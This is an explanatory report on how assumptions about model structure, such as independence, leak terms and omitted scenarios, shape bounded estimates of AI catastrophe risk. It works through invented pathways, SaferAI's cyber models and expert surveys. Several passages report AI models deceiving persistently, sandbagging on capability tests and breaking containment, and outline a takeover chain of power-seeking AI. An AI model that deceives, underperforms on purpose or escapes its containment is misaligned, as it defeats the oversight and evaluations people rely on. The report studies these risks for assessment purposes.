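# Model-form uncertainty in bounded estimates of AI catastrophe risk

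## Bounded risk estimates and the three kinds of uncertainty behind them

A bounded risk estimate gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of some harm, rather than a single number. Engineers and environmental scientists use bounded estimates when they have too little data to defend an exact figure. Data is especially scarce for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, because there is no series of past cases to count. Decision-makers usually compare the estimate's upper limit with a tolerance limit, which is the highest risk that a regulator, a company or a government is prepared to accept. They treat the risk as acceptable if the upper limit is below the tolerance limit.

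The upper limit comes from a model, though, which is a set of steps and formulas that links things an analyst can estimate to the harm itself. The analyst can choose cautious values for every input and still get an upper limit below the true risk, because the model leaves out a way the harm can happen or combines the inputs wrongly. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal either error. This is a serious worry with AI because people who study the subject disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, attackers change their methods when defences improve, and the systems' abilities change from one release to the next.

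### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts distinguish two reasons why an outcome may be hard to predict. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, such as how a die falls or when a pump breaks. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the process. More study can reduce epistemic uncertainty. It can also help analysts describe aleatory uncertainty better, but generally cannot reduce it.

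*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one face has a star, and at most 4/6, because two faces are blank. One could also answer 1/3, the share of visible faces with a star, but that relies on a guess that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Seeing the hidden faces would close the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, but it would not show how the next roll will land.

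Lohn holds that the dominant uncertainty in AI risk comes from ignorance rather than randomness. In Lohn's example, researchers have measured that some models, once they deceive, keep up the deception 85% of the time. That statistic describes random behaviour, but experts still do not know when a model would start to deceive in earnest or how society would respond, and more test runs would not settle either question. This judgement seems right for catastrophes as a whole, but less clearly so for some of the steps leading to them. Lohn grants, for example, that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect ordinary statistics.

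The distinction changes how one should calculate. In *Verified computation with probabilities*, Ferson and Siegrist describe a small poll on a mailing list for risk analysts, which asked what one can say about A + B if A lies between 2 and 4 and B between 3 and 5. Half of the respondents treated every value in each range as equally likely and combined the ranges by simulation. They got a triangular distribution with its peak at 7 and more than two-thirds of its weight between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half added the ends of the ranges and answered that the sum lies between 5 and 9. Ferson and Siegrist side with the plain range. Nobody had told the respondents that middle values were more likely than extreme ones, so the peak at 7 came entirely from an assumption they had added. Some probabilists disagree and maintain that a single probability distribution can express any uncertainty. Ferson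 and Siegrist reply that using a range does no harm where knowledge is good, because the range then shrinks towards the single answer.

### How probability bounds analysis works

Probability bounds analysis calculates lower and upper limits on a probability or distribution from inputs known only within limits. Bounding a probability goes back at least to George Boole in 1854, and explicit algorithms for the main arithmetic operations date from 1990. Analysts have since used the method in health assessments of polluted sites, structural engineering and climate modelling, in some cases with dozens of inputs.

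The analyst first writes a formula that calculates the outcome from the inputs. For each input, the analyst enters only as much as the evidence supports, which may be an exact value, a range, a full probability distribution, or a pair of bounds on a distribution. The analyst must also specify how the inputs depend on one another, or state that this is unknown. The calculation then finds the lowest and highest results that these entries permit. Ferson and Siegrist point out that in many cases these limits are the tightest possible, so only new evidence could narrow them.

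When the uncertain quantity can take many values, such as a loss in dollars or a number of deaths, the limits form a probability box, or p-box. A cumulative distribution is a curve that gives, for every value x, the probability that the quantity is x or less. A p-box is a pair of these curves, with the true curve assumed to lie between them.

A small calculation shows how a bounded risk estimate arises. Suppose that a loss follows an exponential distribution, in which larger losses are steadily rarer. This family of distributions has a single parameter, the mean m, and the probability that the loss exceeds x is e^(−x/m). An analyst wants the probability of a loss above 5 but knows only that m lies between 1 and 3.

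- With m = 1 the probability is e^(−5), or about 0.0067.
- With m = 3 it is e^(−5/3), or about 0.189.

A larger mean always makes a loss above 5 more likely, so every mean between 1 and 3 gives a probability between those two figures. Repeating the calculation for every x traces the two curves of the p-box. Read horizontally, the box shows that the loss with a one-in-twenty chance of being exceeded lies between 3.0 and 9.0. The distance between the curves reflects ignorance about the mean, while their slope reflects the randomness of the loss, which would remain even if the analyst learned the mean exactly.

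In *Engineering analysis with probability boxes*, Faes, Daub and colleagues call this a parametric p-box, because the analyst has fixed the family of curves and left only its parameter open. They contrast it with a distribution-free p-box, which allows any curve between its limits. The choice between them can matter more than the range of the mean. If the analyst in the example drops the exponential family and keeps only the facts that the loss cannot be negative and that its mean is between 1 and 3, Markov's inequality gives an upper limit of 3/5 on the probability of a loss of 5 or more, and the lower limit drops to zero. The range widens from 0.0067–0.189 to 0–0.6 even though the analyst's knowledge of the mean has not changed, so all the extra precision came from the assumed shape of the curve.

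### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its numbers do not describe any real system or threat. It covers a single pathway, meaning a sequence of events that leads from an AI capability or failure to a catastrophe. In this pathway, a malicious group uses an AI system to cause mass harm. The catastrophe happens only if three events occur in the same year.

| Event (invented) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
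|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| AI supplies a skill the group lacks | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Defences fail | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| All three, if independent | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

If the three events are independent, the probability of all three is the product of their separate probabilities. Raising any input raises the product, so the low ends of the ranges give the lower bound, 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001 a year, and the high ends give the upper bound, 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.008 a year. The upper bound is below the invented tolerance limit of 0.01 a year, so on a simple reading the risk is acceptable.

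Even this result is more careful than much common practice. An analyst who treated every value in each range as equally likely would get an average risk of about 0.0019 a year, less than a fifth of the tolerance limit, and might well report only that figure. The bounded estimate at least shows that the ranges also allow a risk more than four times as high, only 0.002 below the limit.

Ferson and Siegrist state that the calculated limits enclose the true result whenever the limits on the inputs enclose the true inputs. In the example, the yearly risk lies between 0.0001 and 0.008 if each of the three probabilities lies in its range and if multiplying them is the right way to get the probability of catastrophe. Either condition can fail. If the true chance that defences fail is 0.6, which is outside its range, the risk could be as high as 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.012, which is over the tolerance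 limit. If the formula is wrong, the true risk can lie outside the calculated limits even when all three ranges are correct.

The published guarantee mentions only the inputs, so readers can easily miss the condition on the formula. Ferson and Siegrist acknowledge the problem. They list doubt about a model's proper mathematical form as the first of three crucial issues in probabilistic engineering, and remark that engineers almost never articulate it. Independence, for example, is an assumption about form that analysts make for convenience. Two events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 occur together with probability 0.06 only if they are independent. In the invented example, there is an obvious reason to doubt this, because a group may be more inclined to try once it knows that an AI system can supply the missing skill.

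The method can address some uncertainty about a model's form as well as its inputs. It can calculate limits that hold whatever the dependence between events, and when an analyst is unsure which of several distributions or formulas to use, it can keep the results of all of them in one envelope. Ferson and Siegrist therefore claim that it can handle "several kinds of model-form uncertainty". That claim is fair, but the analyst has to be able to write the alternatives down, and if all the formulas are wrong, the envelope may not contain the true value. By contrast, Faes and colleagues, in their review of computational methods for p-boxes, set model form aside and deal only with the parameters.

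### Parameter, model-form and completeness uncertainty

The nuclear industry has classified these doubts more thoroughly than most industries, because its regulators have for decades based decisions on probabilistic risk assessment, which models accident sequences and assigns probabilities to their steps. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides epistemic uncertainty into three types.

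Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a model's input values when its structure is taken as given. In a nuclear plant, it includes doubt about the failure rate of a valve, because failures are so rare that there is little data. In the invented AI example, it is doubt about whether the yearly probability that a capable group tries is nearer to 0.02 or 0.10.

Model-form uncertainty is doubt about the model's structure: its steps, the links between them, its equations and its simplifications. Drouin and colleagues call it model uncertainty and apply the term to cases where analysts could represent part of a nuclear plant in several ways, none clearly more correct than the rest. One of their examples is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after cooling is lost. In the AI estimate, the corresponding question is whether the three events are really separate. An AI system that teaches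 a group how to make a weapon might also show it how to get past the defences, in which case two of the three factors in the product partly describe the same event.

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about contributors to the risk that the model leaves out, whether known or unknown. A nuclear analyst may know that earthquakes can damage a plant and still have no earthquake model for it. Analysts also commonly leave out the effects of ageing or poor organisation because they have not agreed on how to represent them. The invented example leaves out every catastrophe that does not involve a malicious group. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, mentions a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach was not a catastrophe, but a risk model that starts with "a capable group tries" cannot include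 an event of that kind.

The boundaries between the three kinds of uncertainty are not sharp. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that changing a parameter's value can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model. In the invented example, setting the probability that AI supplies the missing skill to 1 in effect deletes that step. Omissions are also hard to classify. The same guidance treats an accident-starting event that the analyst has excluded as model uncertainty in one passage and as completeness uncertainty in another. The type of uncertainty can also change over time. A pathway that nobody has thought of is a source of completeness uncertainty. Once somebody describes it, analysts can disagree about how to model it, which is model uncertainty. After they settle that, only its probability is left to dispute, which is parameter uncertainty.

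Ferson and Siegrist go further and regard the whole scheme as somewhat dated. They think it matters more whether an uncertainty consists of randomness or ignorance than whether it enters through a parameter or through the model's form. That is reasonable when choosing a method of calculation. But nearly all of the doubt about an AI risk estimate is ignorance, so their division would put it in a single category. Sorting by source is more useful for judging such an estimate because the remedies differ. According to Drouin and colleagues, analysts have fairly mature methods for parameters, which they can carry through the calculation as distributions. For model form, they mostly try other assumptions and see whether the result changes. For a known omission, they can attempt a deliberately pessimistic side calculation. No calculation exists for contributors that nobody has thought of, so nuclear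 regulators rely instead on safety margins, several independent layers of defence, and monitoring the plant after the decision.

### How far current estimates spread

Published estimates of AI catastrophe risk differ by much more than the 80-fold range in the invented example. Lohn cites a study that brought together "skeptics" and "concerned" forecasters. The skeptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.001, and the concerned group put it at 0.25, a 250-fold gap. In another study, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave a median probability of 0.0038 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

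A gap of that size can arise even if both groups agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. Lohn shows this by splitting an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. The expert states a probability of C/(C + N), which leaves out the ignorance. If both groups have C = 0.0005 and the skeptics have N = 0.4995, the skeptics will say 0.001. If the concerned group has N = 0.0015 and is ignorant about nearly everything else, it will say 0.25. The two groups would then agree completely on the case for catastrophe but differ over the case against it and over how much they do not know. Lohn made these shares up to show what is possible, since nobody had asked the forecasters for theirs. The arguments the groups gave suggest that they did differ on the evidence as well. The concerned forecasters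 stressed that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics stressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading those of others. They estimated the probability that each risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.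 If organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems was highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, both figures fell to 12%, and all 24 risks remained at 5% or higher.

These numbers are far above those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since one tournament counted only events with at least 800 million deaths. The lower threshold is also easy to misread. Axios summarised the top result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions", but a financial loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths would also have counted.

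The survey reports a 95% confidence interval for each average, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The interval describes how precisely the survey estimates the panel's average opinion. It is not a bounded estimate in the sense of probability bounds analysis, because a panel can agree closely and be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The 24 figures also cannot be combined into a total, because the experts were not asked how likely it is that at least one of the catastrophes occurs, the outcomes are probably correlated, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone to make a bioweapon could come under either of the two highest-rated risks. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same threshold, so two people who both answered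 20% may have had quite different models in mind.

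## Listing what an AI risk model assumes

Unlike experts who answer a survey, modelers who publish a risk model have to lay out the pathway they have in mind, so a reader can examine the structure before looking at any numbers. The first step in judging a bounded estimate is therefore to list every choice the modelers made before they estimated anything: which outcomes they counted, which steps they put into a pathway, how they joined those steps, and what they left out.

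Even the small invented example contains several such choices. The analyst counted a single pathway, treated all three events as necessary and independent, and gave each one a fixed probability for the whole year. The table of ranges shows only the assumption of independence.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, that choices of this kind are difficult to revisit later. They also explain that modellers often leave out dependence because the work of accounting for it grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs form 45. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

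### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published an unusually detailed method in December 2025. It is a good one to practise on because the team states many of its assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

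The team first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Its categories allow 560 combinations for cyberattacks, and the team modelled nine, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to top-tier state hackers spying on governments.

In the second step, the team breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. In an invented example, if 50 groups each try 20 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

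The probability of success gets the most detail. The team splits an attack into parts, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK, and joins the parts with three kinds of gate:

- With an AND gate, the attacker must succeed at every part.
- With an OR gate, success at any part is enough, and the attacker can try them all.
- With a CHOICE gate, success at any part is enough, but the attacker can try only one. For example, a thief might send stolen data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but could not risk the exposure of doing both.

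Suppose two independent parts have success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. An AND gate gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. An OR gate gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. A CHOICE gate gives 0.3 or 0.2, depending on which part the attacker picks. The analyst's choice of gate can change the result sevenfold with the same inputs.

The third step is to use incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate all the factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The fourth is to pick a measurable indicator of AI ability. The team used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

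In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team got estimates by prompting a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

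In the last step, the team fits a Beta distribution to each human expert's answer. Each answer includes a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two bounds. A Beta distribution is confined to a fixed interval, which for probabilities runs from 0 to 1. For quantities such as dollars, the team uses a variant called PERT, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the ends of the fitted interval and m is the most likely value.

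The team then runs a single Monte Carlo loop, repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected damage. The team reports the distribution of results across all rounds.

With a single loop, the spread of the results reflects doubt about the average annual damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. An average of $10 million a year could mean losses of about $10 million every year, or a loss of $1 billion once a century. In their abstract, Murray and colleagues promise claims about the probability that annual cyber damages exceed some amount, but their calculation supports only claims about the probability that *expected* annual damages exceed it.

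### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues compared each baseline with two levels of AI: the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that reliably solves every benchmark task. The October 2025 level raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The hypothetical system raised the estimates further. No single factor accounted for the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

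Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top-tier state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, for two reasons. The language model estimated that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrower, more symmetrical one, which lowers the mean.

The PERT formula shows how large that effect can be. In an invented baseline, the most likely damage is $0.3 million and the interval runs from $0.1 million to $5 million, so the mean is (0.1 + 1.2 + 5)/6, or $1.05 million. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at $0.3 million but narrows the interval to $0.2–0.4 million, the mean drops to $0.3 million. Expected damage falls by more than two-thirds, even though the estimator hasn't claimed that AI makes the typical attack less harmful.

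The choice of estimator is also an assumption. Murray and colleagues compared human experts with a language model on the small-firm ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues accept that the language model's totals may be systematically too low, and eight of the nine scenarios depend on the language model. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

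### Which way each assumption pushes the estimate

The most important assumption, made in two footnotes to the methodology paper, is that the model lists every cause of the outcome. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that analysts would normally include a leak term, a probability added for unlisted causes, but they set it to zero "for the sake of simplicity". As a result, an OR gate gives a probability of exactly zero once defenders have closed every listed route, and an AND gate gives zero if the attacker fails at any listed step. Real attackers sometimes find another way, so this assumption pushes the estimate down. Wider input ranges cannot reliably correct this, because no input represents the missing route. An analyst could inflate the listed inputs to compensate, but would have to know how much was missing, which is the same problem as choosing the leak term.

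When a scenario has several alternative paths, the team assumes that they succeed or fail independently. This usually makes the estimate too high, because an attacker who lacks the skill for one path will probably struggle with the others too. In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, independence gives 0.44, but if everyone who could manage the harder path could also manage the easier one, the answer would be 0.3. Independence can also make the estimate too low. If the two paths never work in the same attack, the probability that one of them works is 0.5. The proper remedy is to recalculate with a different dependence, though wider ranges might happen to cover these cases.

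For the steps within a path, the method is better than multiplying average success rates, because the experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed at each with probability 0.1. A random attacker then completes all three steps with probability 0.365. Multiplying the average success rates gives only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, while conditioning each step on the one before gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.336. The estimate would reach 0.365 if the experts assumed at each step that all the earlier steps had succeeded.

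Murray and colleagues did not apply the same care to the links between factors. They point out that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but they do not model this connection. Leaving it out lowers the estimate of expected damage, because the conditions that make attacks easier would also bring more attackers. Widening the ranges for the number of attackers and the chance of success separately does not add the connection to the model.

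The choice of scenarios has a less obvious effect, because omitting scenarios lowers the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards historically common attacks, which might exclude scenarios such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI worm. They argue that novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for everyday cybercrime, where familiar attacks cause much of the damage, but much weaker for catastrophes, which have no record showing which kinds are common. The range given for an included scenario, such as a phishing attack, cannot account for the risk from an omitted one, such as the worm.

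The team also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a real difference. This raises the average effect of AI, so "seven of nine" is not an estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

Another assumption is that tests reveal what an AI system can do. Testers may fail to draw out its full ability, or the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Every factor tied to the benchmark score would then be too low. Murray and colleagues think that if they modelled this possibility explicitly, its probability would matter more than any other input. Wider ranges can help here if an analyst enters a range of abilities that extends above the measured score, so that all the factors rise together. Raising each factor's upper limit separately would also work in a bounded calculation, because the upper bound combines all the high ends. This would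 work much less well in a Monte Carlo calculation, because separate random draws are seldom all high.

The fitted curves can also leave out extreme losses. A PERT distribution has a fixed maximum, and the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average damage, not the spread of possible damage. Murray and colleagues say that this probably understates the total risk if rare, enormous losses make up much of it, and they recommend modelling such losses separately. Raising the maximum corrects some of the error. In the invented baseline above, raising it from $5 million to $20 million increases the mean from $1.05 million to $3.55 million. But the estimate then depends mostly on the chosen maximum, for which there is very little evidence.

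Other assumptions tend to make the estimate too high. In the cyber models, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, whatever safeguards its developer has built. They suggest a simple correction: multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets such access. This turns a structural assumption into an ordinary input with a range. The models also leave out any new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, which makes the estimate too high unless defenders fall behind.

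### Two other structures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite trade-off, analyzing each pathway less deeply to cover more of them. Assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society or nature it could harm. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level.

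The assessors write a scenario for each serious answer, then rate the scenario's severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8. Each likelihood level covers a range of odds. The highest covers 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. A standard table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Wisakanto and colleagues compare these bands to probability bounds analysis, but the resemblance is only partial. An assessor may estimate each step of a scenario separately but still sets the final band by judgement rather than calculation, so the band may not contain the true probability even if every step's estimate is right.

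The way the framework combines scenarios is also a structural assumption. It reports the highest risk level among them so that averaging cannot dilute a severe risk, but this doesn't account for how smaller risks add up. If ten independent scenarios of equal severity each have a probability of 0.005, the probability that at least one happens is about 0.049, nearly ten times the probability of any one of them. The framework keeps a tally of all the scenarios, so a careful reader can spot the problem. When team members still disagree after discussion, the framework uses the highest estimate, which tends to raise the reported risk.

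Its most useful feature here is a compulsory log in which assessors record, for every scenario, their key assumptions, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed. A reader with this log can copy much of the list of assumptions from it.

Writers on AI takeover have often used a much simpler structure, a single chain of conditional steps. The best-known version, from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, has six steps. They run roughly from the development of sufficiently advanced AI, through the deployment of systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these to get about 5%, which he later revised to about 10%. A future in which any step fails to happen counts as no catastrophe.

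A year later, an entrant in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy, kept this chain and varied only the probabilities. The entrant surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk and combined their answers to each step in a statistical model. The headline result was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, although the averages of the survey answers suggested a risk between about 10% and 50%. The entrant's explanation was that multiplying many probabilities gives a small result whenever any one of them is small, so low-risk results are common.

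The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on how the steps are linked. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 0.3 or 0.9, with both values equally likely.

- If the six steps vary independently, the average product is about 0.047, and roughly two-thirds of the combinations give 0.02 or less.
- If one underlying question settles them all, so that every step is 0.3 or every step is 0.9, the average product is about 0.27.

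The range for each step is the same in both cases, but the average risk is nearly six times as high in the second. The entrant recognised that the result held only under quite specific structural assumptions, and called for an expert on AI risk to study them separately. The 1.6% figure is best read as conditional on the chain being right, which varying the chain's inputs could not test.

### When a lower-bound estimate is called an upper bound

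Any AI risk model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower-bound estimates of the total risk. They consider such estimates useful for finding the main pathways or comparing safety measures, but less suitable for setting risk thresholds or showing that a system is safe, which depend on the upper bound.

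That judgement is more persuasive because people who build these models share it. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work, and Anna Katariina Wisakanto helped write the paper. The judgement is still an opinion rather than a measurement, and it applies most clearly to missing scenarios. An assumption such as unrestricted access to AI can make the estimate for a listed scenario too high, and in principle this could outweigh the risk from missing scenarios. That seems unlikely for catastrophes, because modellers have covered so few of the possible pathways.

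The label matters in the invented example because the range of 0.0001 to 0.008 a year applies to only one pathway. Other pathways cannot lower the total probability of a catastrophe, so if the range is right for this pathway, 0.0001 is also a valid lower limit for the total. But 0.008 may not be an upper limit for the total, which could be as high as 1 if nothing is known about the other pathways. An analyst who calls 0.008 "the upper bound on AI catastrophe risk" and compares it with the tolerance limit of 0.01 is treating one pathway's upper limit as a limit on the total risk. A high percentile from the nine cyber models would have the same limitation.

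SaferAI's team does not claim to estimate total risk. Murray and colleagues say that decision-makers would ideally compare a total with their tolerance, but that credible scenarios needed so much detail that the team had to give up breadth. They propose scaling the overall threshold down to the level of the scenarios in the model. If an analyst thought the invented pathway made up half of the total risk, for instance, its share of the tolerance limit would be 0.005, and an upper bound of 0.008 would exceed it. This correction is sensible, but the share is an assumption about everything the model leaves out, so it belongs on the list too.

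Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the confidence placed in it, so that a model's maintainers can see which assumptions new information has undermined. The checklist below covers the assumptions readers are most likely to meet.

| Assumption | Where to find it in a report | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| The model lists every cause (no leak term) | Footnotes to the gate formulas | Too low |
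| Alternative paths are independent | Formula for combining paths | Usually too high |
| Factors do not influence one another | Limitations, under "independence" | Usually too low |
| Familiar scenarios stand for the rest | Criteria for choosing scenarios | Total too low |
| Tests reveal an AI system's full ability | Choice of benchmarks; limitations | Too low |
| Damage has a fixed maximum | Choice of distributions; "tail risk" | Too low |
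| A language model can replace human experts | Section on expert estimates | Too low in the one scenario compared |
| Attackers have unrestricted access to AI | Threat assumptions; "safeguards" or "guardrails" | Too high |
| The worst scenario represents the total | Rule for combining scenarios | Too low |
| Only one chain of steps leads to catastrophe | Diagram or list of steps | Too low |

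## Recalculating the bound under other model structures

Once analysts have listed a model's assumptions, they can vary them one at a time and see how the bounds change. This works if they can specify an alternative to the assumption. In the invented example, two obvious candidates are the independence of the three events and the premise that a catastrophe requires all three.

### Dropping independence

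The probability that several events all occur depends on how much they overlap. An analyst who knows nothing about the overlap can still bound this probability. The upper limit is the smallest of the separate probabilities, because the events cannot all occur more often than the rarest one.

The lower limit comes from adding up the chances that an event does not occur. If three events each have a probability of 0.9, each fails to occur with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one fails to occur is then at most 0.3, so all three occur with probability at least 0.7. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general result is:

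max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These are the Fréchet limits. Ferson and Siegrist credit a 1935 paper by Maurice Fréchet with showing how to bound such calculations without assuming anything about dependence.

In the invented example, the least likely event is an attempt by a capable group, with a probability of at most 0.10. The three probabilities add up to far less than 2, so the lower limit is zero. If the analyst does not assume independence, the range of 0.0001 to 0.008 a year becomes 0 to 0.10. The upper limit is then ten times the tolerance limit, even though the input ranges are the same.

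The risk would reach 0.10 only if AI supplied the skill and the defences failed in every year in which a group tried. Engineers have seen supposedly separate safeguards fail together, so this is less far-fetched than it sounds. Ferson and Siegrist mention backup generators placed side by side, which a single flood can disable, as happened in New Orleans and at Fukushima. If each of two generators fails with probability 0.01, the probability of losing both is 0.0001 if the failures are independent, but could be as high as 0.01 under the Fréchet limits.

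The risk can also cross the tolerance limit with much less than complete overlap. If all three inputs are at their high ends, but AI supplies the skill with probability 0.26 rather than 0.20 in the years when a group tries, the risk is 0.10 × 0.26 × 0.40 = 0.0104.

One reason to expect this kind of dependence with AI is that, as Jackson and colleagues point out, AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose AI systems turn out to be either weak or strong, with equal probability. If they are weak, AI supplies the skill with probability 0.05 and defences fail with probability 0.10. If they are strong, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.70. The averages are 0.20 and 0.40, the high ends of the original ranges, but the probability that both events occur is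 now (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.70)/2 = 0.125, compared with 0.08 under independence. If a group tries with probability 0.10, the yearly risk is 0.0125.

Partial knowledge about dependence can narrow the limits, but it does not always reduce the upper limit, which is the one compared with the tolerance limit. If the analyst is sure that the events make one another more likely, the lower limit returns to 0.0001 but the upper limit stays at 0.10. Showing that each pair of events is independent helps more, although all three events can still coincide more often than full independence would imply. In the example, the upper limit would be 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, still twice the tolerance limit.

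Analysts often handle dependence by running a simulation several times with different correlation coefficients. Ferson and Siegrist show why this is not enough with an example of two quantities, each equally likely to take any value between 1 and 25. If the quantities are independent, their sum is below 10 about 5% of the time. With no assumption about dependence, the probability could be anything from zero to one third. Perfect positive correlation, in which the two quantities are always equal, gives only one sixth, so an analyst who tried every correlation from −1 to 1 could still miss the worst case. The calculation without dependence assumptions gives a wider range, but Ferson and Siegrist add that it takes less computing than a simulation that assumes independence.

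### Envelopes and weighted averages

A rival structure can include different events. Suppose a second analyst argues that AI systems will always be able to supply the missing skill. A catastrophe then requires only that a capable group tries and that defences fail. If these two events are independent, the yearly risk is between 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 and 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. The first analyst could not have found this result by varying the inputs, because the range for the skill step stopped at 0.20.

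The simplest way to use both models is to take the envelope, the range that covers all their results, which here runs from 0.0001 to 0.04. If at least one model is right and its input ranges are correct, the true risk for this pathway lies in the envelope. The envelope's upper limit is four times the tolerance limit.

The Fréchet upper limit of 0.10 also holds for this alternative model, which removes the skill step. A group still has to try, so the risk cannot exceed the probability of an attempt. An upper limit that does not assume independence can therefore hold despite some errors in the list of steps, as long as the least likely step is necessary.

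Bayesian model averaging gives each model a weight, the probability that it is the right one, and averages their results. With a weight of 0.9 on the three-event model and 0.1 on the two-event model, the limits are:

- Lower: 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029
- Upper: 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0112

The upper limit is slightly above the tolerance limit of 0.01. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05 it would be 0.0096, slightly below. It crosses the tolerance limit when the two-event model's weight passes 0.0625, and it is hard to see how an analyst could defend choosing 10% over 5% for a question like this. Unlike the envelope, the averaged range does not enclose the risk under each model, since the risk can be as high as 0.04 if the two-event model is right. Someone who accepts the weights can still use the average as the probability to act on.

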